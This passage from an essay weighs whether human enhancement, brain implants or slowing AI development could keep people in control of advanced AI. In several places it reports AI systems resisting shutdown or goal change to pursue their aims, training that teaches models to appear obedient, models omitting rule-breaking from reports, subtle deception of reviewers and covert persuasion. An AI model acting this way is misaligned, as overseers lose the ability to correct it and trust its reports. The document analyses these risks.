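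The last step is doubtful because, although humans hold most of the power among animals, the cleverest people don't hold most of it among humans. Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to welcome it. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who debated handing the future to AI in late 2026 were against it, even for an AI with good aims. He agrees with them, but warns that strong forces will push towards a handover and that every known alternative also looks bad in some way.

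Others think that AI is dangerous because it is separate from people. Nick Bostrom and others argue this without assuming, as Altman's case for merging does, that an AI would want dominance. They reason that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, has plenty of resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal. It could therefore come into conflict with people while pursuing something harmless. The argument is strongest for an agent with an open-ended goal and a long time to pursue it, and much weaker for one that stops when it has finished a report.

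*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) concludes that developers should build systems that explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of their own. Such a system would leave decisions to people. However, anyone could easily turn it into a system that acts by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having a program carry out the answer.

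Some AI systems may also matter morally for their own sake. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic chance of conscious or strongly agentic AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. If AI agents do matter morally, switching one off might wrong it, and replacing people with agents would create new beings with interests as well as take something from people. Ordinary rules of fairness would be hard to apply to agents that can be copied. For example, if each copy had the same claim to a vote as a person, a company could outvote a town by starting enough copies.

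Mowshowitz also reports that the Center for AI Safety has proposed engineering AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to think they deserve rights. He calls this a terrible mistake that would make AI less capable and less well aligned with people, and could turn it into an adversary. He would prefer that companies not build systems that might deserve rights. He and the Center both want to avoid a situation where people must either share power with their machines or keep beings with real interests in servitude.

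In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They reject the premise that AI is like a new species. With Rishi Bommasani, they now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society, because hospitals, courts and regulators take years to adapt. The slow trials of AI-designed drugs support this view, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know which trials could safely go faster.

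The argument that institutions will slow AI is weakest where institutions have little control. Anthropic handed a quarter of its research and development to Claude in six months, and it needed no regulator's permission. A new business run by agents, like the one Mollick's agent planned, has no established staff or habits to slow it down. Institutions may hold AI back for a decade in medicine but hardly at all in software.

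### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft is trying to keep its AI a tool. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to guide its models with a revised version from 2027.

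The ranking is sensible, because an agent that puts finishing its task above everything else may ignore limits. But agents that stop when a rule blocks them will complete fewer jobs and take up more of their users' time, so customers may prefer a competitor's agents. A written rule affects a model only through training, which may teach the model to appear obedient rather than to obey. A model that leaves obstacles out of its reports could also fail to report that it broke a rule.

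Shutdown helps only if someone notices it is needed, which is hard when people see about 50 records a week from 30,000 agents. The code helps workers even less, since an agent that always obeys the employer can do the surveyor's tenth task just as well as one that doesn't.

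## Whether enhancement could keep pace with AI

A surveyor who loses her tenth task to an AI agent could win it back by becoming better at it than the agent. How long she stayed ahead would depend on how fast each of them improved.

### The clocks

One round of improvement lasts from when someone has a better design until people are using it. For several kinds of enhancement, the table gives this time and the number of new AI models a company would release during it at a rate of one every four months. The four-month interval is a fairly cautious assumption. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November 2026, though models in one family may differ little in ability.

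| Enhancement | Time for one round | New AI models meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing an embryo | 20–25 years | 60–75 |
| A drug | About 8 years of trials and review | 24 |
| A brain implant | About 2½ years at best | 7 or 8 |
| New software for an existing implant | Weeks or months | 1 at most |

The first figure comes from a reply to *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, according to which an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The drug figure is for rentosertib and assumes that its final trial goes well. The implant figure is for Neuracle's NEO, which was first implanted in a patient in October 2023 and won Chinese approval in March 2026. NEO is a fairly simple device. Neuralink has been running its own trials since January 2024.

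Only the item in the last row improves as fast as AI, because it is software. Neuralink's record cursor score came from better decoding of signals from electrodes already in people's heads. Progress in AI therefore speeds up improvement in the machine half of a human-machine pair, but not the human half.

The gain per round also differs. A round of embryo selection might add 5 to 7 IQ points. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei notes that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Testing a drug takes about twice as long.

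If a couple choose an embryo in December 2026 and the transfer succeeds, their daughter will be born in about September 2027 and could become a researcher in the late 2040s at the earliest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, when she would be less than four months old.

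Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants much more research on enhancement, accepts in *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that this objection is partly right. If AI that can improve itself arrives within 15 years, children born now will be too young to help control it. Supporters of the research answer that AI might take 40 or 50 years, and that getting enhanced researchers a decade sooner would then matter. The value of enhancing children as a protection against AI is therefore roughly proportional to the chance that superhuman AI is still more than 20 years away.

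### How far to trust the forecasts

Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI.

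Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8. But METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. By the same calculation, AI alone could have multiplied the pace by anything from 1.2, a modest help, to 2.4.

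From there the group extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate of them, so the agreement between the dates is less impressive than it looks. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November at under 4 per cent. The forecasters decided that their model had been wrong, but a sceptic could as reasonably conclude that the speed-up estimate is too high.

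The group has changed its forecasts before. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. By April, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo had brought forward his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method had "huge weaknesses". One they listed was that nobody knows what length of coding task an AI must manage before it can replace programmers. Forecasters should update on evidence, but readers can't rely much on a date that moves by years within months.

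HotNews.ro also quotes two critics. Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many forecasters had lengthened their timelines as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, and that "enormous inertia" in the real world would delay complete social change. Murray's first point is now out of date, since the forecasters he meant have shortened their timelines again. His second point is about how quickly society changes. AI could outperform every expert in a laboratory while hospitals and courts changed little.

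The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes three possible scenarios, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In the slowest, AI still outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks in 2030. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, that is hard to believe for work a computer can check, but it could still be true for open-ended work.

Early dates for greater-than-human intelligence also have a poor record. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as its target. It also argued that AI would be easier to develop than intelligence enhancement, which has been true so far.

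The exact date of superintelligence hardly matters for the comparison with enhancement. If it arrives in 2034, as the AI Futures Project predicted in its most cautious forecast this year, the girl from the 2026 embryo will be six or seven. She could take part only if superintelligence arrived in 2047 or later.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare enhancing humans to building a cyborg horse with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. A horse with enough machinery could in principle keep up with a racing car, but nobody could have built such a horse before the car or at about the same time, even with a 20-year start.

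Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhancing people to rebuilding an animal that evolved for something else, which they say is harder than building a fast machine from scratch. Vernor Vinge once thought that enhancing human minds would be easier than building artificial ones, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. On speed, Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case, because software is much quicker to redesign than a living brain.

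The horse is also a poor model for people because it never chose where the carriage went. People did, and they could drive a car without being able to outrun it. The comparison shows that people will lose if they compete with AI on ability, but it doesn't show whether they need to compete.

Their second argument is about brain-computer interfaces, which enthusiasts hope will send information from the internet straight into the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver this information, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with what the person already believes and can do, and neuroscientists don't know how the brain stores any of that. Evidence from implants and from tests of human speed supports this argument, since people usually understand information more slowly than it reaches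 them. Implants might still improve how the brain itself works, as well-timed pulses seem to do for memory in people with epilepsy, but those gains are small.

They add in a footnote that if scientists began to work out how the brain represents knowledge, AI researchers might use the unfinished theory before biologists had built anything with it. Progress towards enhancement could then speed up the AI development it was meant to keep up with. This is speculative, but neural networks began as a rough imitation of the brain.

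The last and most general step in the argument is that whatever helps a human-machine hybrid helps a pure AI more. If a person could download experiences and control ten computers with her mind, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster and with a million computers.

A person can add something to an AI's work until the AI is at least as good as she is at every part of it. Clinicians working with an AI, for example, read spinal X-rays better than either could alone. In chess this period lasted perhaps 15 years. It could last longer where people know things that nobody has written down, and the policy writer Dean Ball suggests that a close connection to the brain might let AI draw on such tacit knowledge. But recordings of brain activity can also be used to train AI. Neuralink already trains its decoders on 50,000 hours of recordings, and an AI that learned from such data might eventually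 need the person less.

Knowledge of what a person wants does not pass to an AI in the same way, because even if the AI could predict her wishes perfectly, she would still determine what they were. This matters a great deal if the AI's purpose is to serve her, but it gives her no advantage in competing with an AI whose goals don't depend on what she wants.

The argument about hybrids doesn't apply to people whose brains are enhanced without a machine attached. Yudkowsky and Soares's only argument that these people couldn't keep pace with AI is that enhancing them would take too long, but that argument is sufficient. They also think humanity should be enhancing people anyway, for a reason unrelated to keeping pace with AI.

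### Keeping a grasp on the world

Ball argued for a closer fusion of people with their tools in early 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He regards writing as an early step in that fusion that changed how people think. Long chains of reasoning must have been nearly impossible before people could see their thoughts on a page. Ball expects AI to have as large an effect. He predicts that each person will soon have something like a company of ten expert assistants, then a hundred, then a thousand, and that these assistants will deal with one another in ways their owners can't follow in detail.

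He concludes that enhancing our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the "flood of information, invention, and complexity" to come. He thinks this might not require surgery, because earphones that sense brain activity, or even a breakthrough in the design of screens and menus, might be enough. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this will let people keep pace, but says they may lose their primacy if they don't try.

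Ball's comparison with writing supports the milder half of his case, that a new tool for understanding AI's work could do a lot of good. Writing made people far better thinkers without changing their genes. But children take several years to learn to read, and the alphabet stays the same during that time. A person learning to manage a thousand agents would have to start again whenever the agents changed, which now happens every few months.

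Another reply to the cyborg horse argument is that enhanced people don't have to match AI if they only have to direct it or check its work, because checking work can be far easier than doing it. For example, a simple program can verify each step of the proof about fluids that 10,000 agents wrote, so people can accept the proof without matching the agents' ability.

Enhancement seems less likely to keep pace where only people can judge the work. People at Anthropic review about 50 of the 100,000 records that its systems flag each week. If an enhancement doubled their speed, they would review 100, or one in a thousand. Making reviewers cleverer might help more than making them faster, because a cleverer reviewer could notice a subtle deception that a faster one would miss. But reviewers would then have to become cleverer as AI became better at deceiving them, so people would again have to keep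 pace with AI, which checking its work was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could tell whether an AI's plan for making superintelligence safe would work, because researchers have no reliable test and may not get a second attempt. They compare the researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure that they had found the secret of making gold. They think people need to be able to tell when they really understand something, and that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might have this ability. Such people would still be far less capable than a superintelligence, but they would only need to be capable enough to design a safe one.

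Both camps accept that people could keep control of AI without matching it, but they disagree about what has to happen first.

### Enhancement first

Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies building advanced AI shut down first. Scientists would then enhance a group of researchers, who would have years or decades to solve the problem. They say this can't run alongside AI development, because even people cleverer than Einstein would probably lose a six-year race against an industry that didn't wait for safety. They do not claim to know that enhancement would work, and they want other plans tried too.

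The required gains are large. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, or about 105 IQ points. Only one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about 120 billion people have ever been born. Embryo selection today offers less than half a standard deviation. Enhancing adults looks no quicker. A co-author of a well-known 2023 proposal to raise adult intelligence by gene editing has since called it "very overly optimistic" in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. He still expects embryo editing to work within about two decades.

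In the same discussion, one of the scenario's authors considered raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations. He thought this would take at least 40 years even if everything moved very quickly, because most parents would want to see the first enhanced children grow up before having their own. He also doubted that it would help, since many of the people now racing to build AI are very intelligent, and enhanced people might race faster.

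Benson-Tilsen has several answers to that worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. One is a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. The premise is weaker than it sounds, because a much less intelligent humanity might never build advanced AI. His better argument is that causing a disaster takes fewer good ideas than preventing one. People who want to build powerful AI can learn from failed attempts, while those who want to build it safely may have only one attempt and must understand the problem beforehand. Extra intelligence should therefore help the second group more. That seems plausible, but his sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why enhancement might raise the risk.

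Yudkowsky and Soares also say that enhanced humans would come "pre-aligned", meaning that they would share most of our motives. Vinge's reviewer feared an amplified elite because it would keep human motives, including a love of power. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and propose choosing visibly kind people, enhancing them slowly and surrounding them with good institutions.

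### Both together

Most people who work on AI hope that human abilities and AI will improve together. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* proposes using AI to make people better at solving problems, individually and collectively. A great advantage of this approach is that it improves as fast as AI does. But a tool that does the reasoning can leave its user less able to reason, as the studies of pupils and programmers found.

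The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, gives some idea of how much AI would have to slow for enhancement to keep pace. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Ten years would be enough for one generation of drugs and perhaps four of implants, but a child born from an embryo chosen in 2030 would be only nine in 2040.

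A reader asked why the scenario described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* ignored Neuralink and Merge Labs, when an implant that added three or four standard deviations of intelligence would change everything. The author replied that he didn't expect implants to do that. Even on this slow path, AI would replace most people in their work. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

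### Superintelligence first

Current trends favour the third order, in which AI passes people and then solves the problems that have held enhancement back. It might design better implants, find the genes that matter, or work out how to replace neurons one by one. If Amodei is right that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into a decade, gains that now look impossible could follow quickly. This is probably the only way someone alive today could become a thousand times as capable.

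But by then people would no longer decide whether enhancement happens. An AI with aims of its own would have little reason to make people more powerful, because they might then interfere. A government or company that controlled the only superintelligence would have a similar reason to hold back, since a citizen with a mind like the AI's would be a rival. It might enhance its own leaders and offer everyone else better health. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the likely results of a badly controlled intelligence explosion as the end of the world or a permanent "techno-oligarchy", and most people would be unlikely to get much enhancement in either case.

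If the AI really aimed at what people want, it could offer enhancement to everyone, but much would depend on how its makers had defined that aim. An AI told to keep people happy might decide that they were happier unenhanced, while one told to respect their choices would let each person accept or refuse. Either way, the AI would control access to radical enhancement, on terms that somebody had set earlier. Enhancement could greatly increase people's abilities, but it would not restore their say in the future if they had already lost it.

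Enhancement is slow and weak before superintelligence, when it could make a difference. It is most achievable after superintelligence, but by then people would no longer need it to control AI if the AI were safe, and could not get it if the AI were unsafe.

### What pacing would buy

Several people who build AI now want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he added that "progress will still seem fast". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six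 weeks.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days before each new model helps with research | About 2 months | 3½–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

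The second milestone is delayed more because more generations of models come before it, and each has to wait. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei had called those six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can lose a good part of its lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

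These are medians from a model that its makers had just found to be badly wrong about the present, so the precise figures are not very reliable, but the scale is clear enough. Five months is about 2 per cent of the time an enhanced child needs to become a researcher, and less than half the time that each patient will spend in rentosertib's final trial. It could be long enough to find a dangerous flaw in a model or train more people to examine models. Amodei wants the time for those purposes, and has not proposed pacing as a way to let enhancement catch up.

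A much longer delay would require other countries to slow down too. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down alone for much longer than that without losing its lead. He opposes a pause partly for this reason. Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could switch AI off, despite saying a great deal about controlling AI itself.

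Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A worldwide ban lasting decades would give enhanced children time to grow up. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested making such a ban harder to break by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, which he thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The author who replied thought this might be as good as his own plan or better, but worried that a government with 100,000 hidden chips would then have a long head start on everyone else.

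## Who decides when people and machines are joined

A person could be greatly enhanced and still not be in charge. Suppose a woman's implant and AI assistant let her keep up with the best machines. The software might complete her intentions before she had fully formed them, the company that ran it could change it overnight, and her government might no longer need anything from her. Each of these would limit her control over what happened, and a faster brain would not remove any of those limits.

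### Shared control

The signal from a brain implant is often too weak to steer a robot arm well, so engineers let software finish the movement. In the simplest form of shared control, the arm's command at each moment is a weighted average:

command = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αm*

Here *h* is the movement the decoder reads from the brain, *m* is the movement the software predicts the person wants, and *α* is the software's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the person is reaching for a cup and her signal points 20 degrees to the left of it. If the software guesses that she wants the cup and *α* is 0.5, the arm will be only about 10 degrees off. But if she wanted a glass 20 degrees to the left of the cup, the same correction pulls the arm away from the glass. A larger *α* helps her more when the guess is right, but makes her work harder to overcome the correction when it is wrong.

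Dolan's *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms* describes a partially paralysed man who fed himself with two robotic arms in under 90 seconds. David Handelman and colleagues, who ran that experiment in 2022, needed up to 12 numbers to set the position and angle of both robot hands. The man's brain signals supplied four at a time, and software supplied the rest. A Rutgers University system divides the work of writing in a similar way. A language model suggests phrases, and the user picks one by focusing on it while a sensor cap records her brainwaves. Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* reports that healthy volunteers communicated nearly twice as fast as with ordinary word prediction. They could still spell out their own sentences but lost much of that speed, so a tired user will often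 settle for a suggested phrase that is close enough.

People's sense of being in control is a poor guide to how much control they have. Nathan Evans and colleagues (2015) had volunteers use a brain interface and altered what appeared on the screen. The volunteers usually felt less in control when the screen didn't match what their brain activity had commanded. But when the change corrected a badly aimed movement, they could feel more in control the larger the correction was. If people take credit for whatever turns out well, they will notice the software's contribution less as the software improves.

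Interviews with patients show how differently people can experience similar devices. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) spoke to six people with epilepsy whose implants only warned them of coming seizures. Some felt more in control and more like themselves, while others were distressed and felt they had lost control. Eran Klein and colleagues (2016) interviewed people whose implants stimulated the brain to treat depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One patient had begun to wonder which feelings were their own, which came from the illness and which came from the stimulator.

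Newer brain stimulators adjust themselves. *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved such a feature for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. A patient can easily judge whether her tremor has improved, but a self-adjusting device for mood would be harder to judge because her opinion of it would depend partly on the mood it had produced.

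A better test of authorship than how it feels is whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something else. Most of Casey Harrell's sentences pass this test, because he reads what his speech implant produces and corrects it. The man with two robotic arms controls what he eats but perhaps not the path of the fork, which few people would mind. The test is much harder to apply when the software influences what the person wants.

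### Assistants that change what people want

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to suggest continuations favouring one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. They had accepted or rejected every suggestion themselves, so each sentence was theirs by the usual standard, but the assistant had altered the opinion they were supposed to be expressing. Piumsomboon (2026) warns in *Self++* that users of such systems may be unable to tell their own intentions from the system's suggestions.

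In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Being persuaded doesn't by itself reduce anyone's agency, since good arguments also change people's minds. But Hackenburg's team had found in an earlier study that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

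Hidden persuasion has worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested it on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that this was its purpose. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

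This is good evidence that an assistant can't covertly transform its users' politics within a few months. It is weaker evidence about advice on jobs, purchases or relationships, where people ask for help and may have no settled view. The covert chatbot could also influence people only when the subject came up, whereas an assistant that drafts someone's letters has a chance to do so every day. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if one company's assistant moved everybody in the same direction.

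Users may also invite this influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

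### Patients whose makers went away

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had one of the seizure-warning implants. She came to regard it as part of herself and felt able to do things she had avoided for years. Then its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and the trial's participants were told to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep hers, but there was nobody to buy it from, and surgeons took it out. In 2023 Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook asked whether removing a device that has become part of someone's identity could violate that person's human rights.

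More than 350 blind people received Second Sight's Argus II, a retinal implant that gave them a coarse form of sight through a camera and a processor worn outside the body. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum (2022) that the company stopped making the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Patients still had their devices but struggled to get repairs or advice. One user whose doctors wanted an MRI scan could not find out from the company whether it would be safe with his implant. When a processor broke, its owner had to hope that another patient or a clinic had a spare.

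Both companies failed for ordinary commercial reasons, and most start-ups that make brain implants are in a similar position, with few patients and no profits. A provider that survives can still change or withdraw a product that people depend on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. When the company replaced the model that August, some users protested that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users of an AI assistant can move to a competitor, but someone with a brain implant would need another operation to do so, unless makers agreed on common standards that let one company's software run another's implant.

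### What the law protects

Legislators have focused on who may read brain data. The main American laws and the international text have quite different requirements.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | In force | Protects neural data that companies use, or intend to use, to identify people |
| California, 2024 | In force | Lets people limit how companies use their neural data |
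| Montana, 2025 | In force | Requires consent to collect and share data from neurotechnology |
| Connecticut, 2025 | In force since July 2026 | Requires consent, but covers only the brain and spinal cord |
| MIND Act | Proposed in the US Senate | Would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Adopted, not binding | Asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought |

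The definitions leave large gaps. Connecticut's law would not cover a wristband that reads signals from the nerves of the arm. California's excludes anything a company infers from other information, such as a mood guessed from someone's typing, although the guess may reveal as much as a brain recording. The MIND Act (short for Management of Individuals' Neural Data) would not give anyone new rights by itself, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. UNESCO's recommendation goes further than the American laws, advising against non-medical use of neurotechnology in children and warning employers against using it to monitor productivity. But governments don't have to follow it, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

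Courts will also have to decide what the state may read from people's brains. In Stanford Law School's *Orwell's Last Fortress of Freedom*, the law professor Nita Farahany recalls asking whether the right not to testify against oneself could survive devices that decode information from the brain. The right protects a suspect from having to speak, but an implant that recorded her thoughts all day could make her testimony unnecessary. Chile has gone furthest in protecting such records. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

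None of these measures would have helped Leggett or Second Sight's patients, whose problem was that nobody had a duty to maintain their devices. Medical regulators check whether a new implant or an important software update is safe, but not whether the company will still exist in ten years. A law could require makers to set aside money for long-term support, or to release their software and the designs of spare parts if they close. It could also give patients the right to refuse an update, though this would be awkward in practice because makers would have to keep old versions secure for everyone who refused.

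### Institutions that need people

Good laws on implants would still depend on governments caring what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly weaken governments' reasons to care, even if no AI ever seizes power. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
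2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law, and then use the new law to get richer.
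6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

The second link, that institutions respond to people because they need them, matters most. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out its policies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a king who needs money has to bargain with those who earn it. In the economy, companies respond to people because they have wages to spend. In culture, a song or an idea has so far spread only if people cared enough to repeat it. If AI systems did the fighting, earning and writing, people could object as loudly as before, but their objections would hurt the state or the company much less.

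States that depend on oil revenue provide the closest real example. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, argues that this revenue removes such governments' incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide subsidies and public jobs, but their citizens lack political power. That suggests a milder version of the sixth link, in which people live comfortably on terms they cannot change. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive a windfall if they are strong enough beforehand. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and there has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone does.

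Few pensioners work, but governments still serve them. Pensioners can vote, and they have working children who would object if the state abandoned their parents. This apparent counterexample to the argument shows that people can keep influence for decades after employers stop needing them, as long as they belong to a society that still needs most of its members.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues' account includes feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow the process. He argues that people who expect to lose their place will organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese state's control of its economy producing different results from those in the United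 States. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI itself arrives.

He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but his own examples fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument rather well. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 because they went on strike and the studios still needed scripts. A strike puts no pressure on employers who don't need the strikers' work, so resistance has its best chance early, while people's labour is still needed.

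*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal companies through which AI agents could own property and be held responsible. It answers the worry that these companies would grow rich at people's expense by pointing out that people will keep the right to vote and regulate AI, and could redistribute the wealth to those who lose their jobs. This would be enough if voting remained effective. Kulveit and colleagues' third link gives a reason to doubt that it would, because laws need officials to enforce them and voters need independent information to know what to ask for. If AI supplied both the enforcement and the information, elections could continue but have less and less influence on what governments do.

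Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they can take the decisions back. People can do this if they keep the legal right to decide, a workable replacement for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A hospital that replaced its doctors with AI might keep the legal right to reverse the decision for decades after the last doctor able to work without AI had retired. The replacement is therefore the condition most likely to fail first, and a government could test whether one still exists by running a service without AI for a week.

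### Whether enhancement would restore the need

If people lose influence because nobody needs them, making them more capable would help only if enhanced people added something that AI could not. Enhancement is unlikely to keep pace with AI for long. Even if it did, employers and states would need only the enhanced people.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies tend to be more equal when wars require a large share of the population to fight. When a few expensively armoured horsemen decided battles, those who could afford armour had most of the power. If a few thousand people with costly implants could direct a country's AI systems, they would have similar power. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) lists inequality among the main problems with enhancing healthy people. Unequal bargaining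 power might be more serious than unequal ability, because a government that depended on enhanced people could neglect everyone else without much risk.

People might lose influence even if they are still needed. *Who's in Charge?* argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams win business because they are efficient, but the AI's judgement displaces that of the human members, important work could drift away from human values even though every team includes a person.

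Cheap or free enhancement would address unequal access, but people would still face pressure to accept it. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for clients, and each starts with benefits worth 10. The price and medical risk of enhancement reduce a person's benefits by 2, but an enhanced competitor can take 4 from an unenhanced one. In each pair of numbers, Ana's result comes first.

| | Ben refuses | Ben enhances |
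|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Ana enhances | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

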